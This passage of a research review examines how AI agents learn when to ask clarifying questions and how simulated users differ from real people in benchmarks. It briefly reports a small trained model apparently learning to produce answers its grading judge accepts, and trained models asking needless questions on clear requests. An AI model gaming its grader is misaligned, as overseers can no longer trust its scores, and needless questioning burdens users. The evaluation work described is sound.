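An agent that doesn't ask about a missing detail may be unable to tell that anything is missing, or it may have a habit of carrying on regardless. Training experiments can help separate these explanations. Suppose a model passes 80% of tasks with full information and 20% when it has to ask. After extra training, it still passes 80% with full information but now passes 50% when it has to ask. Its skill at the task hasn't changed, so its failure to ask was at least partly a learned habit.

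This inference is stronger when the training is brief, because a few hundred examples can change a model's habits more easily than they can teach it a new ability. Researchers also need tasks with no missing information, to detect a model that has only learned to ask questions on every task.

### Rewarding questions on HiL-Bench

Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on HiL-Bench tasks. They trained it separately for database and software work, using 120 tasks for training and 30 others for testing in each case. The model received 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of a run, it also received between 0 and 1 point, equal to the share of blockers it had found.

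A model that asks four questions and uncovers all four blockers in a task earns 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2 points. If it also asks ten useless questions, it earns 1.2, and if it asks nothing, it earns 0. The model earns no points for solving the task, so any rise in the pass rate is a side effect of learning to ask.

The penalty for a useless question is mild. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one is worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so a question adds points on average if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. This suits HiL-Bench, where every task has at least three blockers, but a user with an ordinary request might not want to answer six questions for every useful one.

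The table shows the Ask-F1 scores that Elfeki and colleagues report.

| Test tasks | Before training | After training on the other kind of task | After training on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | 30% | 46% |
| Software | 4% | 12% | 21% |

Training on the same kind of task also raised pass@3 from 11% to 24% on database tasks and from 1% to 7% on software tasks. For comparison, GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, passed 17% of all the database tasks. Each test set has only 30 tasks, so the pass@3 gains amount to about four database tasks and two software tasks, and luck could explain much of them. The Ask-F1 gains are more reliable because each test set contains over a hundred blockers.

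Elfeki and colleagues consider the transfer between database and software tasks the strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting gaps it can't fill by itself. The transfer shows that the model didn't only memorize which database terms tend to be vague. It also didn't simply ask more questions, since precision improved as well as recall. But it could have learned a simpler rule that works on both kinds of task, such as asking several narrow questions, one at a time. Tasks with no blockers would help distinguish judgment from a simple rule, but HiL-Bench has none.

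The experiment also lacks a full-information score for the trained model, so it doesn't show directly that its skill at the tasks stayed the same. The reward makes a large improvement in programming unlikely, but the model may have improved at exploring databases and code, which is how agents discover most of the blockers.

### AskBench and training against written criteria

AskBench, from February 2026, includes the missing comparison. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) took exam-style questions in mathematics, medicine, science and logic, and had a language model remove details and list them. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes "a patient" with chest pain. The tested model must answer by its third turn. A second language model, the judge, plays the user, reveals only what the tested model asks for, and grades the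 answer.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, with rewards based on the list of missing details. Before the last turn, the model received:

- 1.0 for a question that covered every detail on the list
- 0.8 for a question that covered some of them
- −0.8 for a question that covered none
- −2.0 for answering instead of asking

On the last turn, the agent received 1.0 for a correct answer, −1.0 for a wrong one, and −2.0 if it was still asking questions. The last two rows of the results table come from IN3, an older collection of vague and clear requests.

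| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on incomplete questions, all subjects | 33.2% | 61.5% |
| Obtained every missing detail before answering | 21.4% | 67.9% |
| Correct on complete medical questions | 65.3% | 93.6% |
| Correct on complete maths questions | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| Correct on incomplete maths questions | 42.2% | 73.0% |
| Asked about vague requests | 64.7% | 94.1% |
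| Answered clear requests directly | 100% | 62.5% |

The overall rise from 33.2% to 61.5% is hard to interpret because the model also improved on complete questions in most subjects. Some of that improvement is suspicious. A companion model, trained to correct false claims in questions, scored 99.2% on the complete medical questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be better at medicine than Gemini, but it may have learned to write answers that the judge accepts, since the same judge supplied the rewards in training.

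The maths results avoid this problem. Accuracy on complete questions rose by only 2 points, so the model had not become much better at maths or learned to fool the judge about it. On incomplete questions, accuracy rose by 31 points, and the model obtained every missing detail in 83% of runs, up from 34%. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a model can fail because it doesn't ask questions rather than because it lacks skill.

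Prompting alone didn't have the same effect as training. Zhao and colleagues also told the untrained model to act as an expert and ask about any missing key information. This raised its accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 49.1% across all subjects, but the model did slightly worse on maths. So at least in maths, training did more than make the model willing to ask, because telling it to ask didn't help.

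The trained model also asked when it didn't need to. The IN3 percentages fit a sample of 17 vague requests and 8 clear ones, which would mean it asked needless questions about three of the clear ones. Eight requests are too few for a precise rate, but the reward makes over-asking likely. The model lost 2 points whenever it answered on an early turn, and it got no credit for answering a complete question at once. Zhao and colleagues suggest adjusting this bias to suit how disruptive an interruption is for the user. Adding complete questions to the training would be the obvious way to try this.

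Reinforcement learning doesn't always improve on imitation, in which a model learns to copy example dialogues. In AskBench, reinforcement learning led to 61.5% correct answers on incomplete questions, compared with 42.5% for imitation. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested two standard reinforcement-learning methods on a task where the model has to work out which object a user means, and neither improved on the imitation-trained model it started from. In one run, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice dialogues, and by the end it answered after a single question in 84% of the dialogues that needed two or three.

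### Changing the system around the model

When a new harness makes the same model ask better questions, the model's underlying skill hasn't changed, because its weights are the same. Codex's rise from 7% to 53% in HiL-Dynamics is an example. But Trinh and colleagues found no set of instructions that worked best in every harness, and some that helped in one harness made results worse in another.

In *Ask or Assume?*, Nicholas Edwards and Sebastian Schuster instead split the work between two agents. One reads the record of the work so far and looks for missing information, while the other explores the project and edits the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, this design solved 69.4% of 500 underspecified SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent running the same model.

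The single agent's prompt also told it to check for missing information at every turn and question the user if it found any, according to ScienceToStartup (2026), a site that summarizes research papers. The improvement therefore seems to come from giving the job of noticing gaps to an agent that isn't also writing code. The timing of the questions fits this explanation. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article about the paper's June revision, reports that the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, while the pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages.

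The pair also chose well when to ask, mostly asking on tasks where an agent with no user struggles. It asked questions on 344 tasks and none on the other 156. An agent with no user solved 78% of the 156 but, calculating from the overall figures, only about 44% of the 344. The pair solved 66% of the 344, and the answers helped it solve about 74 more of them than the agent with no user. With another model, Kimi K2.6, the same design also solved 69.4% of the tasks, but it asked questions on 87% of them and averaged 8.7 questions, compared with 3.1 for Claude on the tasks where it asked.

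It is less clear how much of the possible gain the design achieved. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* gives 70.4% as Claude's score with full information, which would mean the design achieved almost all of it. ScienceToStartup attributes the same 70.4% to an agent whose prompt said that the issue was incomplete and required it to ask before starting. If the second account is right, an agent simply ordered to ask solved as many tasks as the more elaborate design, whose advantage would be that it asked the user nothing on nearly a third of them.

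The design did less well in a comparison on another coding benchmark, where *CONTRA* found that it was one of the methods that often missed necessary questions.

### Judgment or the habits of one simulator

The main objection to this training is that the model practises with a single simulated user, so it may learn that user's habits instead of when to ask. In HiL-Bench, the same Llama model decides which questions count in both training and testing. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) also describes a training method with one fixed simulator.

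Learning to word questions in ways the gatekeeper accepts can explain only a little of HiL-Bench's gain. The gatekeeper wrongly rejects about 9% of relevant questions, so a model that learned to avoid all of these rejections would raise its recall by about a tenth, whereas Ask-F1 on database tasks more than doubled. Learning the gatekeeper's rule of one answer per question could explain more, because a model that split its questions would score higher without noticing any more gaps. The gatekeeper might also make more mistakes on questions from a model trained to get answers from it than on the questions Elfeki and colleagues used to check it.

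Zhao and colleagues checked AskBench by having three judges grade the same 50 dialogues. The judges agreed on whether the final answer was correct at least 96% of the time, and the trained model kept its lead under a different judge. The researchers also had two other models write the user's replies in those dialogues and found the replies broadly similar. This similarity doesn't show that the trained model would do as well with a person.

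The best evidence about people comes from general conversation. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, the usual approach in this research. Another was trained on messages real people had sent to chatbots.

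Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's reward with that simulator, but people preferred the trained assistant to the original only 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. The assistant trained with the simulator based on real messages won 58.1% of its comparisons with the original. It also did well with role-playing simulators it hadn't trained with, while the assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse with the more realistic one. Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator didn't help. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also found that the choice of simulator affects the trained assistant's quality, though it tested the assistants on a benchmark instead of with people.

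Suh and colleagues rewarded the overall quality of conversations rather than clarifying questions, so their result doesn't show that training on HiL-Bench or AskBench would fail with real users. A simulator's personality also has less effect on an exchange about a missing filename than on a conversation about a short story. But the study does show that training can raise a model's score with the simulator it trained on without helping people, and neither Elfeki and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues tested their trained models with people.

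Agents that use tools have done better when the user changed. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on customer-service tasks with a clear, cooperative customer. They then tested the models with a customer whose sentences each had a 40% chance of reaching the agent as "inaudible".

| Benchmark | Customer in the test | Before training | After training |
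|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | Clear | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| τ²-Bench, retail | Partly inaudible | 32.0% | 41.2% |
| ToolWOZ, bookings | Clear | 77.3% | 85.5% |
| ToolWOZ, bookings | Partly inaudible | 69.0% | 74.6% |

When the customer became hard to hear, the trained 4-billion-parameter model lost 11 to 13 points and the untrained model lost 8 to 15. Most of the gain from training carried over to the hard-to-hear customer. The same language model played both customers, so the experiment tests whether the agent can cope with lost information, not with a different personality. In a small trial with two different simulators, each agent at first did better with the simulator it had trained with, but the pattern reversed after more training.

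Training agents with the customer who is hard to hear didn't reliably help, and neither did getting them to ask more. On ToolWOZ, a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made agents ask five times as often after a garbled message, but success changed by less than 2 points. These small models had trouble keeping track of what they knew, and listed about half of the details they had already received as missing, so their failure to ask was not just a habit.

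Bao and colleagues had the agent write down, before each action, what the task required, what was still missing and how it was trying to fill the gap. During training, they compared attempts that had reached the same point and rewarded the choices that led to success from there. With the partly inaudible customer on ToolWOZ, a 2-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 76.8% of tasks, compared with 72.0% under the standard method. With the clear customer, it did 5.4 points better than the standard method.

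## Comparisons of simulated users with people

A simulated user can distort a test by breaking its instructions, or by following them but behaving differently from a person. Suppose a test measures whether an agent asks which list "the team" means, and the simulated user is told to name the project list only when asked. If it names that list in its opening message, it breaks the rule and the agent no longer needs to ask. Waiting for the question and immediately replying with a complete sentence would follow the rule, but a real manager might have typed "the usual one" or replied three hours later.

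Researchers can check whether a simulated user follows its instructions by comparing its messages with its private notes, but they need people to do the same tasks to find out whether it behaves like a person.

### Whether simulated users follow their instructions

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) scored the simulated user separately from the agent. GPT-5.5 was the agent throughout, and seven models took turns playing the customer on 375 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench family. For each task, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about six pass-or-fail criteria based on the customer's notes and instructions, then graded the conversations against them. A customer's score is the share of conversations in which it met every criterion. Scores ranged from 60% for GPT-5.4-mini to 86% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

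The most common fault was giving information too early. Under the instructions, the customer should wait until the agent asks for a detail, but in one phone-support task the customer opens with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." The agent was supposed to find out who was calling, but now it passes the task without showing whether it would have asked.

When the simulated customer made the mistake of giving information early, pass rates were only 4 points lower on average, compared with 52 points lower when it strayed from its goal. Among successful conversations, however, GPT-5.5 asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls when the customer had given information early. In all, 24% of the successful conversations contained at least one broken rule.

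GPT-5.5's success rate ranged from 64% to 80% depending on which model played the customer, and the number of questions GPT-5.5 asked varied by 25%. Question counts from such a benchmark therefore partly reflect the choice of simulated customer.

The grading is imperfect. On the phone-support tasks, a program could check whether the customer had carried out the required actions on the phone. It found 54 conversations with a missed action, but Opus had passed 23 of them on every criterion, so customers probably break this kind of rule more often than their scores reflect.

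A simulated user can follow one rule about disclosure and break another. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) audited a simulated user that was told to answer only what the assistant asked and to give one detail at a time. It volunteered only 1% to 3% of the details it gave. But 20% to 31% of its answers contained two or more hidden details, usually because the assistant had asked about a broad topic. An assistant can therefore get the details it needs with fewer and vaguer questions than the designers intended.

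### Three simulators on the same incomplete requests

The choice of simulator seems to matter less when the user has little to do except answer questions. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on incomplete or contradictory requests in computational science, such as a request to simulate the flow around a cylinder without giving the fluid's speed or viscosity. The assistant may ask one question per turn and then writes a full specification. The benchmark records whether the specification is right and whether the assistant settled every gap with the user instead of filling some silently.

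The researchers kept Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant on 80 requests and changed only the model that played the user.

| Simulated user | Right specification | Right, with every gap settled by asking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 42.5% |

The values in the right-hand column differ by only three requests out of 80. With every simulator, the assistant also reached many correct specifications by guessing, so that finding doesn't depend on how one model answers.

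These simulated users had a much narrower job than τ-bench's customers. They answered one question at a time from a reference text, and told the assistant to make a reasonable assumption when the text didn't cover something. This probably explains much of the stability. But agreement between three language models given the same text and instructions doesn't show that any of them answers like an engineer who hasn't fully worked out a request. Somasekharan and colleagues didn't test people in the user's role.

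### People in the customer's role

Two studies from 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people, who read the customer's notes and then typed their own messages to the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people in the United States with 31 simulators on the same 165 tasks, with three people for each task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% with the most helpful one.

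One task about returning an air purifier shows how simulators make it easier for the agent to get the information it needs. The agent asked for a name and zip code, and for the order number if the customer had it. GPT-4o, as the customer, gave its name and zip code in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. A person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", got an authentication error, tried again with a username, and later answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. That conversation took eight turns.

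People used three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. On a subset of 50 tasks, people put 32% of their words into their first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. People were also less polite than the simulated users and more likely to object when the agent made a mistake. In an airline task, the agent pulled up the wrong booking, and a person replied "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologized, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to one that the agent had just said was for a different trip. Asking a simulated user like this for confirmation does little to prevent mistakes.

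Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of behaviour, outcomes and ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The researchers discarded conversations in which a model judged that the person had played the role badly, so people who misread the notes or lose interest are underrepresented. The gap between simulators and ordinary customers may therefore be wider than measured.

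Telling the simulator to behave more like a person didn't solve the problem. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, and show frustration after mistakes. It became less polite and gave less information up front, as intended, but it expressed uncertainty too often, in 13% of its messages, compared with 7% before the change and 6% for people. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

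A simulator that sounds human may still not pursue a person's goals. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated messages with real ones, including answers to clarifying questions from the ClariQ competition. When Claude 4 Sonnet played the user with only a short topic instead of a description of what the user wanted, its score for passing as human rose from 0.62 to 0.84. Its similarity to the real user's messages fell from 0.21 to 0.19 because it drifted from the user's goal. Tests of whether agents ask clarifying questions depend more on what the simulated user reveals, and when, than on how convincing its wording is.

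### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) studied people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first ran all 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and four models in turn simulating the customer. GPT-4o's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

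They then chose 18 tasks for people to try, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. They picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five, which set the average simulated success rate at 50%. The table shows the results for people aged 18 to 34. The last column is the average absolute difference between simulated and real success rates at each level of difficulty.

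| Participants | Agent success | Average difference from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation's estimate of the agent's success was about right on average, though not at each level of difficulty. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, it overestimated success by 9 points. Across all ages in the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of Standard American English speakers' tasks and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English speakers' tasks. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 points. The researchers recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American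 Vernacular English, and adjusted for age, education and experience with AI, but the groups may also differ in other ways that affect these conversations. Differences in success between countries were small enough to be due to chance.

Simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks, where people succeeded 30.8% of the time after five simulated failures. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. Some tasks may have failed all five times by chance, so new runs would produce some successes even with a simulated customer. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, where people in the United States reached only 39.0%. But there were only three tasks at each level, so one awkward task could account for much of that drop.

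Agents asked a question in 56.3% of their messages to people and 51.8% of their messages to the simulated customer. The simulated customer asked questions in 18.8% of its messages, about twice the rate for people.

The causes of failure also differed. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. With simulated customers, they blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures and the customer alone for 40%. With people, the figures were 24% and 62%. People misunderstood their tasks, were ambiguous, or did only part of what the notes said. A good agent might have prevented some of these failures by asking what the customer meant, even where the researchers blamed only the customer.

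### People who say only that a plan is wrong

Both studies used customer service, where an agent follows a policy that specifies much of what to ask. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) left more of the choice of questions to the agent. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as assigning passengers to two vehicles. The agent gets a short request and a set of records, and the user has notes containing facts missing from the records, such as "vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00".

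The user answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing. After the agent submits a plan, the user can accept or reject it, and the agent may revise it twice. A program scores every plan against the true conditions, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for an impossible one.

Nineteen people played the user in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks and wrote 321 replies. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the agent. The table compares the people with an ordinary simulated user, which received the notes and answering rules in a single prompt, and with a version that the researchers calibrated on the human replies.

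| | People | Ordinary simulator | Calibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply, without spaces or punctuation | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Notes revealed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Correcting fact left out after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plan feasible | 91.5% | 93.9% | 92.4% |

The ordinary simulator differed most from people in how it responded to a wrong plan. If the agent sent vehicle 1 on a route ending at 11:00, for example, the simulator nearly always explained that the vehicle had to be back by 10:00, so the agent could fix the plan without asking anything. People often said only that the plan was wrong, so the agent had to find out why.

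The ordinary simulator revealed slightly fewer notes per reply than people did, and the agent's first plan was infeasible in 48% of runs with the simulator, compared with 33% of sessions with people. After revisions, 6% of final plans were infeasible with the simulator and 8% with people. A benchmark that scores only the final plan would miss that the simulator was less helpful at the start. With 22 tasks, some of these differences may be due to chance.

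The study's rules may also partly explain the 43%. Participants had instructions to answer only specific questions, so some may have thought they weren't allowed to explain a rejection. The website blocked ordinary pasting, which would encourage short replies. The participants also weren't dispatchers or nurses, though they had notes, an automatic check of each plan, and optional hints to compensate. A dispatcher whose own vehicles were about to be late might explain the problem more readily.

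### How the researchers calibrated their simulator

Tang and colleagues divided each reply into three decisions instead of asking one model to behave naturally:

1. **How to react.** A program decides at random whether to accept a plan, reject it, hint at the problem or state the correction, using rates observed in nine of the participants. It also sets the length of the reply and the maximum number of facts.
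2. **What to reveal.** A language model picks the notes that the agent's message literally asks about, and keeps any numbers exactly as written.
3. **How to say it.** A second call to the model writes the reply, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

The program sets how often to withhold a correction, so the model's tendency to be helpful can't override that choice. The persona prompt that Zhou and colleagues tried left all such choices to the model.

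Across 11 measures, including length and the number of facts revealed, the calibrated simulator was about half as far from people as the ordinary one (0.213 compared with 0.395, where 0 is a perfect match). The 0.213 is probably somewhat too low, because the version used had the smallest distance of several the researchers built, and they calculated that distance on all 321 replies, including those they had used to set the rates. About 1% of the calibrated simulator's answers were wrong or invented.

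### What agents found out from the calibrated user

The researchers then tested four models on all 43 tasks with the calibrated user. To measure whether agents asked about the right things, they calculated how much each missing fact mattered:

regret = the smallest possible value, over all plans, of the larger of two losses: the plan's loss if the fact holds, and its loss if it doesn't

For an agent that knows only the records, the 10:00 deadline for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353, which means any plan the agent picks without asking will be at least 35% worse than the best plan in one of the two cases. The notes also say that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but this fact has zero regret because the same plan is best whether or not it is true. Many tasks include such look-alike facts, which sound important but don't change the best plan. An agent that asks about everything would learn both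 kinds of fact equally often.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Relevant facts obtained | Look-alike facts obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the models had all the facts from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the failures came from missing information. The three models that regularly asked questions obtained relevant facts only slightly more often than look-alikes. On the 17 larger tasks with exact solutions, they obtained look-alikes at least as often as relevant facts, even though GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there.

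Tang and colleagues conclude that agents barely prefer the facts that matter. This is partly unfair, because regret generally depends on what the note says, which an agent can't see before it asks. For example, a note saying that vehicle 2 had to return at 9:30 instead of 10:40 might have changed the plan. Under the value-of-information rule, a question can be worth asking because of the answers it might have received, even if the answer changes nothing. The share of relevant facts that agents missed is stronger evidence of a problem than their questions about look-alikes.

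Feedback hid much of the difference between agents. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing, but its average loss fell from 0.98 on the first plan to 0.62 on the last, because an agent can learn from a rejection that something is wrong, and possibly what. Loss on the first plan is therefore a better measure of asking than loss on the last.

In this comparison, agents planned badly without the missing facts, and swapping the simulators changed little. DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible on 14 of 24 tasks with the ordinary simulator and 16 with the calibrated one, compared with one or two when the user supplied all the facts at the start.

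### Cost, repeatability and rankings

The usual argument for simulated users is practical. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a study of clarification in software development, used a simulated user because it allows large, repeatable experiments with much less time and effort. Conversations with people are hard to repeat. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) found that when two people used the same assistant on the same maths problem, their ratings of it differed in 85% of pairs, and by more than one point out of ten in 56% of pairs.

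Dou and colleagues paid crowd workers about $10,000 for 909 conversations, or $11 each. HiL-Bench's leaderboard has 41 entries, and testing each one three times on 300 tasks would take 36,900 runs. Using people as the users would cost about $400,000 at $11 per run, and programmers would charge more than crowd workers. One of the more faithful simulated customers in Jain and Sandhu's study cost less than two cents per conversation.

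A simulator doesn't have to resemble people closely if it ranks assistants in the same order as people do. *SimulatorArena* tested this with 107 people, who used nine models as assistants for maths tutoring and for writing documents. It compared their ratings with ratings of conversations between the same assistants and simulated users, using rank correlations over 27 combinations of assistant and type of task. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. An ordinary simulator reached 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Simulators with a profile of a particular user's knowledge, preferences and style reached 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of the human evaluation.

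These correlations are high enough to separate good assistants from bad ones but too low to rank assistants of similar quality. They may also be inflated, because the researchers extracted each profile from the real conversation the simulator was meant to match. For example, a profile that describes a student as struggling could reflect a poor tutor as well as a weak student.

How a simulated user discloses information can also change which system ranks highest, particularly when scores are close. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) used a simulated user whose willingness to reveal information depended on how the companion chatbot behaved. Removing the information that controlled this shifted the ranking of chatbots by more than chance would explain, although no individual chatbot's score changed detectably.

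None of these studies tested whether tool-using agents rank in the same order with simulated users as with people. The three human studies each used a single agent: GPT-4o in *Lost in Simulation*, GPT-5.2 in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in *Ask2Decide*. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the order holds.

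### Which findings about asking hold up

The simulators' differences from people push results in several directions.

| What the simulated user does | Likely effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Volunteers details early | Agents succeed more often and ask fewer questions |
| Explains what is wrong after a mistake | Agents that didn't ask recover too easily |
| Knows every answer and gives it clearly | Asking looks more useful than it would be with people |
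| Releases only answers that match a list | Asking looks less useful than it would be with people |
| Never loses patience | Needless questions look harmless |

Experiments with an ask tool are most reliable on whether an agent asks at all. The user says nothing until the agent calls the tool, so an unrealistic reply can't affect whether the agent asks a first question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 11% ask rate on LHAW's programming tasks would be about the same with a real person, provided the instructions were the same. The strong effects of prompts and harnesses on asking are reliable for the same reason. An unrealistic reply could affect later questions, since a curt or confusing answer might lead an agent to ask again or give up.

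In conversational benchmarks, where the user writes freely from the start, the number of questions is a much less reliable measure. An agent looks less inquisitive with a customer who opens with a name and phone number than with one who types "need to return something". This bias makes the agent look worse, which fits the slightly higher rate of questions that Seshadri and colleagues saw with people.

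How much asking helps is uncertain, because LHAW's simulated user always had the missing detail ready, whereas real users forget things or misread the question. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated participants answered more accurately than people, and simulated pupils and searchers knew too much. The 31 points that Claude Opus 4.5 gained by asking on LHAW's MCP-Atlas tasks are therefore probably closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

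HiL-Bench and InteractComp probably have the opposite bias. Their strict simulated users often reveal less than a person would, so agents that ask questions might do better with people.

If the people in *Ask2Decide* are typical, recovering from a wrong guess is likely to be harder than tests with an ordinary simulator suggest. An agent that relies on the user to correct its drafts would more often learn that a draft is wrong but not why, and would then need to ask the question it had skipped.

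Tests can't measure **how many questions are too many** if their simulated users never tire of answering. The simulated customer in τ-bench stays until it has achieved its goal. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated shoppers with real purchase records and found that the simulation was least accurate for people who ended up not buying. These may be the people an agent would lose by asking too many questions. The simulated phone owner in iPrefBench kept answering despite Claude Sonnet 5's needless requests, but a real owner might have stopped replying before the agent reached the questions that mattered.

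Differences between agents are believable when they are large and every agent faced the same user. Changing only the simulated customer moved the same agent's success by 9 points in one study and 15 in another, so gaps of that size between τ-bench scores with different simulators may not reflect any difference between the agents. HiL-Bench's simulator varies less because it uses a fixed list of answers, and the 39-point rise on its leaderboard is much larger than those gaps. But a simulator can still favour agents that suit its way of answering, and only testing several agents with the same group of people would reveal that.

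## Records of agents in use

Companies that sell agents have records of real people using them for their own tasks and accidentally leaving out details. The doubts about simulated users don't apply to these records. But because the details weren't removed on purpose, there is no list of what each request lacked.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. Its unit of measurement is the turn, which starts when Claude begins work and ends when Claude finishes, when it asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. Claude also classified the sessions, including the reason for each stop.

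Claude asked for clarification more often as goals became more complex. People interrupted more often too, but their interruptions rose more slowly. Anthropic's text doesn't give the percentages. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, reports that on the most complex goals Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. These figures are consistent with Anthropic's text. Claude's rate is 2.3 times people's, and 7.1% lies between the overall interruption rates for new users (5%) and experienced ones (about 9%).

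The 16.4% rate is per turn, while Claude Opus 4.5's 73% on LHAW's MCP-Atlas tasks is per run, so the two are not directly comparable. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns. If each turn independently had a 16.4% chance of containing a question, 51% of four-turn sessions would contain at least one. The real share could be quite different, because questions may cluster in a few sessions and complex work probably takes more turns.

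The table shows the most common reasons why Claude stopped, across tasks of all kinds.

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of the experiments that remove details test the kind of stop in the third row, which accounts for only about one stop in eight. The largest group, choices between approaches, is harder to interpret, because Claude may be asking about something only the user knows or about two options that the user would find equally good.

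Some interruptions may point to questions that Claude should have asked. In 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. If that share was the same for the most complex goals, users interrupted for this reason in 2.3% of turns there, about as often as Claude asked about a vague request (2.1%). Some of those interruptions only corrected mistakes, though, and no question would have prevented them.

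### Two comparisons that both give "more than twice"

Reports of the study give different baselines for the finding that Claude asked questions twice as often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* and TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls* compare the most demanding tasks with the simplest ones. Kostov's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reposts a list of Anthropic's main findings that compares Claude's questions with human interruptions.

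Anthropic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions more than twice as often as people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. If the 16.4% figure for Claude's ask rate on the most complex tasks is right, both the interruption rate on those tasks and Claude's ask rate on the simplest ones must be below 8.2%. The ratio of questions to interruptions is probably smaller on simple tasks, because Claude's questions increase faster with complexity than interruptions do.

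Anthropic interprets the rise as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. This is plausible, but complex tasks also have more details that users can leave out and more steps at which an agent can ask, so an agent that asked at random moments would also ask more often as tasks became more complex. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, which makes Claude Code plan before editing, may affect the result.

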